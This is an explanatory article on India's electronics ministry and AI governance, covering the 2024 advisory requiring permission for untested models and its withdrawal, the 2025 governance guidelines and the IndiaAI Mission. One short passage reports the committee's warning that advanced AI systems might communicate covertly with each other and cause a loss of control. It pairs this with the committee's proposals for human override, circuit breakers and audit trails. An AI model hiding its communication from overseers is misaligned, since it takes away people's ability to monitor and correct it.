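# India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and AI governance

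## The ministry, its legal powers and the March 2024 advisory

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles internet policy, electronics and digital services for India's central government, and leads its work on artificial intelligence (AI). India has no law specific to AI, so the ministry has relied on the laws it already administers. Its view of whether those laws are enough has changed. In March 2024 it asked technology firms to get government permission before releasing some AI models. In November 2025 it published guidelines that treated existing law as enough, and in October 2026 its minister said that the risks of AI warrant a law.

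A cabinet minister heads the ministry, with a minister of state as deputy. Ashwini Vaishnaw held the cabinet post in March 2024 and was still answering for the ministry in Parliament that December, as MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) shows. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state, did much of the public arguing over the permission requirement. Jitin Prasada had taken over that post by November 2024, when he gave the reply in MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024). The senior civil servant is the Secretary. S. Krishnan held that post when he gave the interview in LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026), days before India hosted an international AI summit.

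### The IT Act, the IT Rules and safe harbour

MeitY's main instrument is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's general law on digital platforms and computer offences. Much of the ministry's power over AI firms depends on the Act's category of "intermediary", which predates chatbots. *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on the ministry's letters, cites section 2(w), which defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service concerning that record. The definition covers telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Rules made under the Act in 2021 (the IT Rules) list what intermediaries must do and define "significant social media intermediaries" as social networks with at least five million registered users in India.

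A chatbot fits this scheme awkwardly because it composes its own answers, while a web host carries what other people wrote. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, pointed out in 2024 that the IT Rules do not expressly include AI models in the definition of an intermediary. The government has never decided whether AI services as a class are intermediaries. In July 2026 it told Parliament that the answer depends on each service's nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a news agency report.

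The definition matters because section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what their users post. If someone uploads a defamatory video, the victim can pursue the uploader, but the platform is protected if it has met certain conditions. The main one is due diligence, which the IT Rules spell out. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of prohibited content, including obscene material, impersonation, misinformation, threats to the security of India and anything that breaks another law. A platform must tell its users not to post such content and make reasonable efforts to stop them. It must also take prohibited content down within set times after a court order, a government notice or a complaint from someone who has been impersonated.

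According to MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, an intermediary that fails in these duties loses its safe harbour and becomes open to action under any law in force, including the penal code. The platform must then defend itself in cases it could previously have had dismissed. Although losing safe harbour is not itself a conviction, it is a serious threat to a company that carries millions of posts a day.

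The Act also gives the government a more direct power under section 69A, which allows it to order the blocking of content on specified grounds. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes sections 69A and 79 as the two legal routes to removal. Both concern content, and neither lets the ministry license an AI product before its release. Tripathy found no other provision in the Act that does.

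An advisory is a letter in which the ministry tells firms how to meet their duties. It needs only an official's signature, whereas the government must lay rules made under section 87 of the Act before Parliament for thirty days. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group of lawyers in Delhi, describes that requirement as a means of legislative oversight. Sinha (2024) writes in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that advisories have no statutory force and merely inform the public about existing law. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) adds that, as the rules stood until March 2026, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence.

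The ministry has described its letters in stronger terms, telling Parliament in February 2024 that an intermediary that ignored its latest advisory would be "automatically losing exemption from liability". Both accounts can be true of a letter that only repeats the IT Rules, because a firm that ignores it is also breaking the rules. They conflict when a letter asks for something the rules do not require, as one did in March 2024.

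### Deepfakes, Gemini and an election

The letter of 1 March 2024 followed two others about deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images that imitate real people). According to Sinha, the ministry asked significant social media intermediaries in November 2023 to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. It sent an advisory to all intermediaries on 26 December, the date given in both its answer to Parliament and the March letter. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, dates the second advisory to 23 December.

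The December advisory stayed close to the IT Rules and included no requirement to seek permission. In it, the ministry told platforms to inform users at registration and at every login what content was prohibited, to warn them of criminal penalties, and to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. It also asked for simple reporting tools inside apps and an end to advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

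Days before the March letter, Google's chatbot Gemini angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Chandrasekhar called the answer a direct violation of the intermediary rules and of criminal law. *A tale of two advisories* (datenschutz notizen, 2024) reports that he also wrote on X that a platform's unreliability did not exempt it from Indian law. A general election was due to begin in April, and IAPP (2024), the privacy professionals' association, describes the March letter as part of a wider government effort against election misinformation.

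The ministry had also announced in 2022 that it would replace the IT Act with a new statute, the Digital India Act, but by March 2024 it had not published its draft. The law firm AZB & Partners understood from press reports that the ideas in the March letter came from the work on that draft (*MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024). If so, the letter presented parts of an unfinished law to firms before Parliament had seen any of it.

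### What the letter of 1 March asked for

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is a two-page advisory addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group, signed it.

Under the advisory, firms were to ensure that the AI on their systems did not let users create or share content prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b). They were also to tell users, for instance in the terms of service, that they could lose their accounts and be punished under the law for unlawful posts. Tripathy reads both demands as restatements of Rule 3. Firms were also to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". This went further than the IT Rules, which do not mention bias in general, and the advisory did not define the term.

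The next clause, on permission, covered AI models, generative AI, software and algorithms that were "under-testing / unreliable". It said that firms could offer these to users on the "Indian Internet" only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". It also required a label stating that the output might be fallible or unreliable. To make sure users noticed, firms could add a "consent popup", which users have to accept before continuing.

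A separate paragraph covered synthetic text, audio and video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. The ministry advised any intermediary whose tools could create such material to label it or embed a permanent, unique identifier in its metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. The identifier was to show that the material came from that intermediary's system, or to identify the user, the intermediary or the "first originator" of the deepfake.

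At the end of the letter, the ministry warned that breaches of the Act or the Rules could lead to the prosecution of platforms and, where identified, their users. It told firms to comply immediately and to send it an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

The letter is inconsistent about whether compliance is mandatory. Firms are "advised" and "requested" to comply, but they "must" have permission. The letter does not specify how to apply for permission, which official would decide, or what evidence of testing would be sufficient.

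### The argument over prior permission

The government's case began with the platforms' conduct. According to the March letter, intermediaries were "failing to undertake due-diligence obligations" that had bound them since 2021, and the ministry had already reminded them of those obligations in December. On this view, the letter was an escalation against firms that had ignored milder measures.

On 4 March, Vaishnaw argued more broadly that firms should test a model before releasing it to the public. "This is necessary for the safety of citizens", he said in Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety*, and also for the safety of the democratic process. He plainly had Gemini in mind. In BestMediaInfo's *Not good for society to make untested AI model public* (2024), he said that some people had apologised for not testing a model properly before uploading it,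 and that an apology afterwards was not good enough given the reach of social media.

Chandrasekhar argued that complying was in the firms' own interest. In a post that The Wire quoted, he called permission, labelling and consent an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". On this reasoning, a company that had cleared its model with the government and warned its users would be in a stronger legal position if the model then did harm.

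Vaishnaw's argument has some merit, because a faulty chatbot on a service with hundreds of millions of users can mislead many people before anyone corrects it, and a few weeks before an election the correction may come too late. But this is a reason to test models, and in its letter the ministry asked companies to seek permission. Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard for AI models, no certification scheme and no recognised laboratories, so an official deciding on an application would have had no standard to judge it by.

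Sinha immediately noticed a gap in the insurance argument. If the letter only repeated existing law, what provision allowed the government to protect a firm that had broken that law? And if permission was a benefit, why should start-ups go without it?

Among critics' other complaints, the most common was that the terms were vague. No Indian law defined "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI, and Sinha added that the words have no accepted meaning in the scientific literature. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a media-law site, observed that no AI platform seemed able to guarantee that its technology was fully reliable, so a restriction on unreliable models appeared to cover all of them. Read literally, the letter of 1 March required government permission for every generative AI product in India.

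The advisory also had a weak legal basis. It cited the IT Act and the IT Rules in general but named no provision that empowered the ministry to demand prior approval. Tripathy said the demand was arguably an overreach, an attempt to create AI licensing without the legal power to do so. Sinha also thought it unwise to extend the IT Rules to a new field while 17 petitions challenging their constitutionality were pending in court.

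Start-ups protested the loudest. Founders argued that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the wait for approval, and Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the letter a "bad move by India". Others warned of a new "license-raj", the Indian name for the system of industrial permits that the country largely dismantled in 1991. The requirement lasted two weeks, so nobody can check these predictions. The reasoning is still sound, because an approval process is hardest on firms with little money and few lawyers.

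### Who had to comply

The ministers responded to the start-ups by publicly narrowing the advisory's scope. Chandrasekhar wrote on 4 March that it was aimed at "significant platforms" and that start-ups would not need permission. Vaishnaw said the same day that it applied to social media platforms. Health and farming services were exempt, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*. Vaishnaw also denied that the advisory was a "regulatory framework" and said it was not binding, although his ministry had written to the same firms about prosecution three days earlier.

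The ministers' posts on X had no statutory effect and did not change the advisory's text. A court asked to apply the advisory would have found it addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform" or "start-up", as AZB & Partners noted, and a start-up can have a very large number of users. Lawyers could only assume that the ministers meant "significant social media intermediary", the nearest legal term.

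In practice, the ministry seems to have used a short list of recipients. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the December letter and both March letters went to the same eight: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat. Adobe, which makes image-generating software, and the Indian AI developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not get the revised letter, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*.

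Krutrim was left off the list, although its chatbot had launched in India only weeks before and had given users answers full of errors and fabrications. The Internet Governance Project compared the mild official reaction to Krutrim with the uproar over Gemini and concluded that sorting firms by size would do little about the harms of AI. Listing large social networks but not Krutrim makes more sense if the government was worried about how far a bad answer could spread before the vote, rather than about unreliability itself.

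### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the letter on the evening of Friday 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. The table compares the two versions. It uses the ministry's text for the first version and, for the second, clause summaries by Lexplosion (*MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, 2024), AZB & Partners and JSA.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
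|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission and a label | A label only |
| Warning to users | A consent pop-up may be used | A consent pop-up or an equivalent may be used |
| Unlawful content | Content barred by Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content barred by any other law |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Unchanged |
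| Terms of service | Must explain the consequences of unlawful content | Unchanged |
| Synthetic content | Label or metadata pointing to the tool, the user or the originator | Label or metadata, which must also identify anyone who alters the content |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution | Unchanged in substance |
| Timing | Immediate, with a status report in 15 days | Immediate, with no report |

The newspaper report *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching untested AI* quotes the revised permission clause. Under-tested models "should be made available to users in India only after appropriately labelling" their possible fallibility. The revision extended the clause to "further development on such models", so a company that built on someone else's under-tested model also had to label its product.

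Relief at the end of the permission requirement drew attention away from the duties that had expanded. The duty to keep out unlawful content now covered every law in force, and the tracing of synthetic content now included later changes to a file. IAPP and JSA also count the threat of criminal prosecution among the additions, but the letter of 1 March already contained it. The criticism of the platforms became sharper, if anything, and now described them as "often negligent" in their duties, as quoted by the Press Trust of India in LatestLY's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models, calls for labelling content* (2024).

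The new text still did not define "unreliable" or include the ministers' exemptions for start-ups. Tripathy thought the labels would be easy enough to provide but the clauses on bias and metadata would be onerous. Bias can enter a model at any point from its design to its use, and tests devised for English are inadequate for the many Indian languages with gendered nouns. Tracing content to its origin had already caused technical problems for services such as WhatsApp.

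### Agile policy or rule by letter

Nachiappan (2024), a research fellow at the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, saw the episode in *India's Nimble AI Approach* as evidence of a government that adjusts quickly. He faulted the first letter mainly for giving so little detail about its scope and effects, but he admired the correction. The ministry heard the objections, dropped the permission requirement within two weeks and left firms to balance innovation against risk themselves, while making it clear that "the hammer will be nearby" if AI tools fed misinformation. He expected the change to speed up AI adoption in India and pointed to the money already flowing in. His main example, Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata, dates from September 2023, before either letter, so it cannot show that the reversal reassured anyone.

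The lawyers were more troubled by the method. Sinha compared the affair to the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer, but said the response this time was "bullish rather than contrite". The law firm Saraf and Partners, in its *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* (2024), doubted that even the revised letter was enforceable in itself, yet concluded from its language and from officials' remarks that the government expected firms to treat it as compulsory. Tripathy explained that firms might do so because ignoring the letter could turn out to breach the due-diligence rules behind it, putting their safe harbour at risk. Few companies would risk that protection over a technical question about the legal status of advisories. They would comply, so no court would rule on whether the ministry had the power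 to make the request.

The ministry's quick retreat counts in its favour, but the lawyers' account explains more of what happened. Most of the faults in the March 2024 advisory were ones that formal rule-making tends to catch. The advisory left a key term undefined and required permission without setting out a procedure for getting it, and an exemption existed only on social media. The ministry told Parliament that it had consulted widely before issuing the IT Rules in 2021. In March 2024, objections came after it had issued the demand, and it made the correction in a second letter that had no firmer basis in the Act than the first.

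The ministry has not reinstated the prior-permission requirement, and its November 2025 guidelines advise against mandatory approvals. The rest of the March 2024 advisory lasted longer. Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms* describes a later letter that cites the advisories of 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024 as earlier instructions, and labels and traceable metadata for synthetic content became legally binding requirements in 2026. The ministry also continues to use advisories. A draft rule in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) would make compliance with them part of due diligence under section 79. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the ministry issued another advisory asking platforms to share government takedown notices with the users they affect.

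## Relying on existing law in the 2025 India AI Governance Guidelines

While the ministry was sending advisories to platforms, it was also preparing a general AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (the Guidelines), which it released on 5 November 2025. In this non-binding document, a committee of officials and outside experts argued that India could govern AI with its existing laws, amended where necessary.

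### How the committee wrote the Guidelines

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group under Ajay Sood, its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group wrote a draft report, which the ministry published for consultation in January 2025. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. In July it appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final text.

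Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. He had also served on the subcommittee, as had Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT. Most of the other members worked for the government. The membership list includes nobody from a digital-rights or consumer group.

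The emphasis changed between January and November, despite the overlap in membership. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report from the day of the launch, describes the draft as focused on minimising risk and the final text as focused on promoting innovation within guardrails. The drafters also cut much of the material taken from NITI Aayog and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments use. The law firm AZB & Partners saw more continuity. Its *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) treats the Guidelines as a way to put the draft's recommendations into practice.

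AZB & Partners' description fits the governance mechanisms. The draft had already proposed a coordinating committee, a technical secretariat, an incident database and voluntary commitments, and the final guidelines keep versions of all four. The principles changed much more. Independent Directors Databank (2025) lists eight in the draft, including "privacy & security" and "human-centred values & 'do no harm'". The final list has no separate privacy principle and omits "do no harm". At the launch, Sood nevertheless said that "Do No Harm" defined the spirit of the framework (News On AIR, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

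### The seven sutras

The committee called its principles "sutras", after the Sanskrit word for an aphorism. It adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank:

- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, people will not adopt AI and its benefits will not spread.
- People First: humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
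- Innovation over Restraint: in the committee's exact words, "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".
- Fairness & Equity: AI should promote inclusive development and not discriminate.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, to the extent technically feasible.
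- Safety, Resilience & Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies and use resources sparingly.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group, considered Innovation over Restraint the most consequential of the seven sutras. In The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, it argued that the sutra creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain, which could make people who depend on the state for essential services test subjects for risky systems.

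Read literally, the sutra is only a tie-breaker, and it favours only "responsible" innovation, so a regulator with good evidence of harm could restrict a product without departing from it. But where evidence is scarce, the arguments for and against a product will often look evenly balanced, and the committee acknowledged that India still had to collect data on AI harms. At least until that data exists, the sutra would probably work much as IFF feared.

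### The case against a separate AI law

The committee argues that the government should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. It says existing laws already cover most harmful uses, and the government can close gaps with targeted amendments. It adds that voluntary measures can deal with emerging risks, and that some may become mandatory as the industry matures. It therefore concludes that a separate AI law is "not needed given the current assessment of risks".

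#### Regulating uses

Under this approach, the sectoral regulators that already supervise each industry do most of the work. The RBI would deal with AI in banking, for example, and the securities regulator with AI in trading. These regulators know their industries, and a test suited to credit scoring would be little use for medical diagnosis. Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) agreed in *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations* that tests must differ between sectors. But their research on Indian healthcare had found large gaps in shared knowledge of what data developers used and where they built their models. They doubted that coordination between government bodies would be enough to manage the risks.

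The sectoral approach is also poorly suited to dangers that originate in a model itself. The committee warned that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating with each other and cause a "disruptive loss of control". A general-purpose model with that tendency would pose the same danger in every industry that used it, and no sectoral regulator would be the obvious one to examine it.

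IFF had asked for the strictest standards to apply to the state's use of AI, but the committee proposed no special duties for public bodies. It did not call for public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, or for a right to a human alternative in essential services.

#### The reach of existing laws

To support its claim about existing law, the committee matched harms with statutes. The table gives most of its examples.

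| Harm | Laws the committee listed |
|---|---|
| Impersonation with a deepfake | IT Act; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (the criminal code) |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act; IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act |
| Using copyrighted work without permission | Copyright Act |
| Discrimination by a recruitment tool | Statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes |
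| Distorting markets through algorithmic trading | Securities and banking statutes, with regulators' guidelines |

These examples show that victims would often have a statute to cite, but not that the statute would help them. The data protection law was not yet in force when the committee relied on it, as Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) pointed out two days after the release. The committee also listed open questions about that law, including how far its exemptions cover training on public personal data.

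The discrimination statutes in the table protect particular groups or deal with pay. IFF wanted mandatory tests for unequal effects and protection against proxy discrimination, in which a system disadvantages a group by using data that stands in for caste or gender.

The committee accepted that existing laws work only with "predictable and timely enforcement". It suggested a master circular, a single document listing the rules that apply to AI, to help companies comply. Sinha (2025) argued in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that the committee had identified weak enforcement as the main problem but offered little beyond telling regulators to be vigilant.

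#### Closing the gaps by amendment

Some of the gaps in existing law are narrow. India bans using prenatal scans to determine a foetus's sex, because parents have used the results to abort girls. AI models that read radiology images could make the ban easier to evade, so the committee asked for a review of the law. A short amendment might be enough to close this gap.

The gap in the IT Act is much wider. The committee wanted the Act to define the roles of developers, deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) and users, and to clarify how the term "intermediary" applies to systems that generate content. It also conceded that safe harbour did not appear to cover many of these systems. An amendment to the Act would have to specify what each party is liable for.

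The government was slow to update the IT Act. Mohandas and colleagues noted that Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, said in January 2025 that there was no hurry over the Digital India Act, the IT Act's planned replacement. By July 2026 the government had still not settled which AI services count as intermediaries. Targeted amendment is a reasonable alternative to a new law only if the government makes the amendments.

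The committee also supported changing copyright law in developers' favour by adding an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The exception would include protections for rights holders. The committee left the details to a separate committee under the industry department.

#### Voluntary measures first

The committee preferred voluntary codes, standards and audits at this stage because companies can adapt them quickly and regulators can learn from the results before writing binding rules. It proposed incentives for taking part, such as government endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity.

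The India AI Governance Guidelines acknowledged that "voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability" and suggested other ways to hold firms to account. Most of these are also voluntary, such as publishing transparency reports, self-certification, internal policies and monitoring by competitors. The main exceptions are hearings before regulators or parliamentary committees and technical controls built into AI systems. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) called the approach "trust but verify later" and argued that self-regulation in fast-moving, profitable industries often delays accountability.

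In line with this preference, the committee advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licences, "unless deemed necessary". This is a clear move away from the March 2024 demand for permission, although the exception leaves room for a similar demand. The committee also included advisories among the instruments that regulators may choose.

#### The assessment of risks

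Ravindran said at the launch that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". Krishnan said that the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act quickly if the need became urgent.

The committee's conclusion depends on its assessment of the risks, which rested on thin evidence. It recommended a risk framework and a national incident database because policymakers lacked data on AI harms in India. That lack of data was also a poor basis for drafting a detailed law, so waiting was defensible. But the committee could not show that the risks were low, because nobody had yet measured them.

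The committee also allowed for later legislation, since its long-term plan includes "new laws to account for emerging risks and capabilities". When Vaishnaw said in October 2026 that the risks of AI warranted a law, his position was consistent with the committee's reasoning, although it differed from its conclusion.

### Managing risks and sharing liability

The committee sorted AI risks into six categories:

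- malicious use, such as deepfakes or the deliberate corruption of a model's training data
- bias and discrimination
- transparency failures, such as using personal data without telling the person concerned
- systemic risks from market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change
- loss of control over AI systems
- threats to national security, including cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

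It also called for special protection for children, whom recommendation algorithms can harm, and for women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes. Indian companies can use the categories to identify risks, but the categories have no legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a system's risk level determines what its provider must do.

#### The incident database

The proposed database would collect reports of harm resulting from the development, use or malfunction of AI systems. It would be federated, with sectoral regulators and other authorised bodies keeping their own databases in a common format and a national system querying them. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports, and policymakers would use the findings to improve the risk framework.

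The promise of no penalties is meant to encourage companies to report openly, since a company that expects a fine has good reason to keep quiet. But it gives them little positive reason to report. India already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team within six hours.

Mohandas and colleagues also argued in their comments on the draft that a database cannot replace an assessment before deployment, because it records harm after it has happened. They doubted that public bodies would know enough about the systems they had bought to report on them well, and wanted researchers and civil society groups to have access to the database.

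#### Graded liability

Under the proposed graded liability system, an organisation's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. A hospital that used a diagnostic tool as instructed would be less responsible for an error than a developer that skipped safety tests. The committee noted the RBI committee's advice to tolerate a first or one-off failure in finance, because AI systems can produce unexpected results despite reasonable precautions. It added that the rule of law remained paramount.

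The committee listed factors but did not specify how much weight each should have, what penalties would follow or who would bear the burden of proof, so a court could not apply them as they stand. In a summary from 15 February, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government acknowledged that it was still unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

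#### Keeping systems under control

To guard against loss of control, the committee recommended that people review critical decisions and be able to override an AI system before it causes harm. It recognised that this fails where systems act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed share trading. It suggested using circuit breakers in those cases, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and other automated checks. Critical sectors would also need regular testing and audit trails, which are records that investigators can use to reconstruct what a system did.

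The committee recommended that India "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, whereas it only encouraged most other safeguards. But its practical guidelines for industry do not mention human oversight, and it left sectoral regulators to turn the recommendation into rules.

### DEPA and the techno-legal approach

A techno-legal approach builds a legal requirement into a system's design, so that, in the committee's words, "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Tech Policy Press had complained that the draft left unclear whether the term meant regulation by design or merely better software for regulators. The final definition is regulation by design, with some help to regulators as a by-product.

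The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system first used in finance. DEPA lets people share their data through consent tokens, which are digital records of what they have agreed to. An adapted version, DEPA for AI Training, applies the idea to training data.

On 31 October 2026 the ministry launched a handbook for this version, with support from iSPIRT, whose co-founder Sharma had sat on the drafting committee. Sood summed up the method as "the model travels to the data" (webindia123, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) lists the framework's four parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy.

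Suppose a start-up wants to train a diagnostic model on a hospital's records. The two sides first agree on an electronic contract that limits the purpose of the training. The start-up then sends its model to a controlled computing environment, where the model learns from the records without the start-up seeing them. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to the training so that the model reveals very little about any single patient. The system also tracks where the data came from and how the start-up used it.

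The committee acknowledged that privacy techniques can make a model perform worse on some tests, and that DEPA for AI Training does little to govern a model once training is over. A hospital, for example, could protect its records perfectly while the finished model gave poor advice to patients elsewhere. The committee therefore wanted audits for bias, explanations of automated decisions and sectoral rules alongside DEPA.

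Mohandas and colleagues doubted that the state was ready for techno-legal methods. They cited a blockchain land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

The handbook's launch has not yet resolved these doubts. Abrar described DEPA for AI Training as a draft framework, with pilots planned in finance and healthcare. The projection that it could bring $500 billion of AI-driven value by 2030 was made before those pilots.

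### A deepfake under the Guidelines

Suppose a man uses a video app to make a deepfake of a well-known doctor recommending a fake cure, posts it on a social network, and takes money from people who believe it. The committee's reliance on existing law works for some parts of this case but is a problem for others.

The law covers the man himself well. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes cheating by impersonation using a computer, and the criminal code covers cheating by personation, forgery and defamation. These offences apply even though software produced the video. The police still have to find him, which is one reason the committee asked for better training for police and prosecutors.

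The social network is an intermediary and keeps its safe harbour if it meets its due-diligence duties, which include taking the video down after the doctor complains.

It is much less certain whether the company that makes the app is liable. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for third-party content only if it does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the data. Since the app generated the video, the company would probably have no safe harbour. But the doctor would still need to show that the company itself had broken a law, and the offences above are aimed mainly at the impersonator.

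Under graded liability, a company that advertised celebrity impersonations and had no safeguards would bear more responsibility than one that checked for consent and marked its output as synthetic. If the app ran on another firm's model, that firm's conduct would matter too. The committee proposed these distinctions, but a court could not rely on them until they were in a statute or rule.

The doctor might also object that a developer had trained the model on her public videos, but it is unsettled whether the exemptions in the data protection law cover such training. A watermark could have warned viewers, although the committee noted that malicious users can bypass such tools. The ministry has since required labels on synthetic content through the IT Rules. Labels help with detection but do not determine who should compensate the people who lost money.

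### Progress on the action plan

The Guidelines do not commit the government to their recommendations. Matthan (2025), who sat on the drafting committee, explained in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the government would decide which to implement. The action plan sorts the recommendations into short-, medium- and long-term steps without giving dates.

By mid-February 2026 the government had amended the IT Rules to deal with deepfakes, ahead of most of the plan's short-term items. The Press Information Bureau's summary still listed the risk framework, the master circular and the incident database as future work. In April the government set up an inter-ministerial body in place of the governance group the committee had proposed, and the DEPA handbook followed in October.

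Only the accountability measures had a timetable. The committee wrote that the ministry "may publish a schedule" to ensure compliance with them "in the next 9-12 months". IFF took this to mean that the ministry would consider binding rules if voluntary measures had proved inadequate by then. The wording is less definite, since "may" does not commit the ministry to act and the period could refer to either publication or compliance.

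The period, counted from the release, ran from August to November 2026. Before it ended, the ministry had begun considering a new law. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), the paper was still overdue on 6 December.

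## Building capacity through the IndiaAI Mission, the Safety Institute and the AI Impact Summit

India needs to be able to test AI systems whether it relies on existing laws or writes a new one. Much of the government's AI policy rests on the view that India must first build up its own computing power, data, models and expertise. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, applied this view to poorer countries at a United Nations meeting in July 2026. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he argued they had to close the gaps in their capacity before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance.

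According to MeitY's summary, the Guidelines recommend access to evaluation datasets and computing power for safety testing. For example, a state health department checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Tamil would need Tamil questions with answers that doctors have checked, enough processors to run the model thousands of times, and people who can interpret the results. Without these, the department would have to trust the developer's own tests, which may cover only English.

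This is a good argument for paying for testers and test data, but a weaker one for subsidising companies that build models, since each new model also needs testing. The government has funded both, but the largest share of the money goes to computing power, which is used mostly to build and run models.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, while the ministry's demand for prior permission was still in force. The Mission has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million), or about $1.2 billion. The government's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, sets out seven "pillars":

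- Compute Capacity: a shared pool of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models
- Innovation Centre: Indian foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks
- Datasets Platform: a single site for non-personal data, now called AIKosh
- Application Development Initiative: AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward
- FutureSkills: university courses and training labs in smaller cities
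- Startup Financing: money for young AI companies
- Safe & Trusted AI: testing tools, checklists and governance frameworks

Spending has been much slower than the headline budget suggests. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru, puts actual spending in 2024–25 at only 19.24 crore rupees. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the following year, then lowered its estimate to 800 crore, and budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Using the lowered estimate, the total for the first three years is less than 18% of the Mission's five-year budget.

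#### Subsidised processors

Spending is low partly because the government pays part of the hourly price of using GPUs instead of buying most of them itself. Data-centre companies bid for a place on an approved list, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time through an online portal. In February 2026 users paid under 100 rupees an hour, against more than 200 on the world market, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

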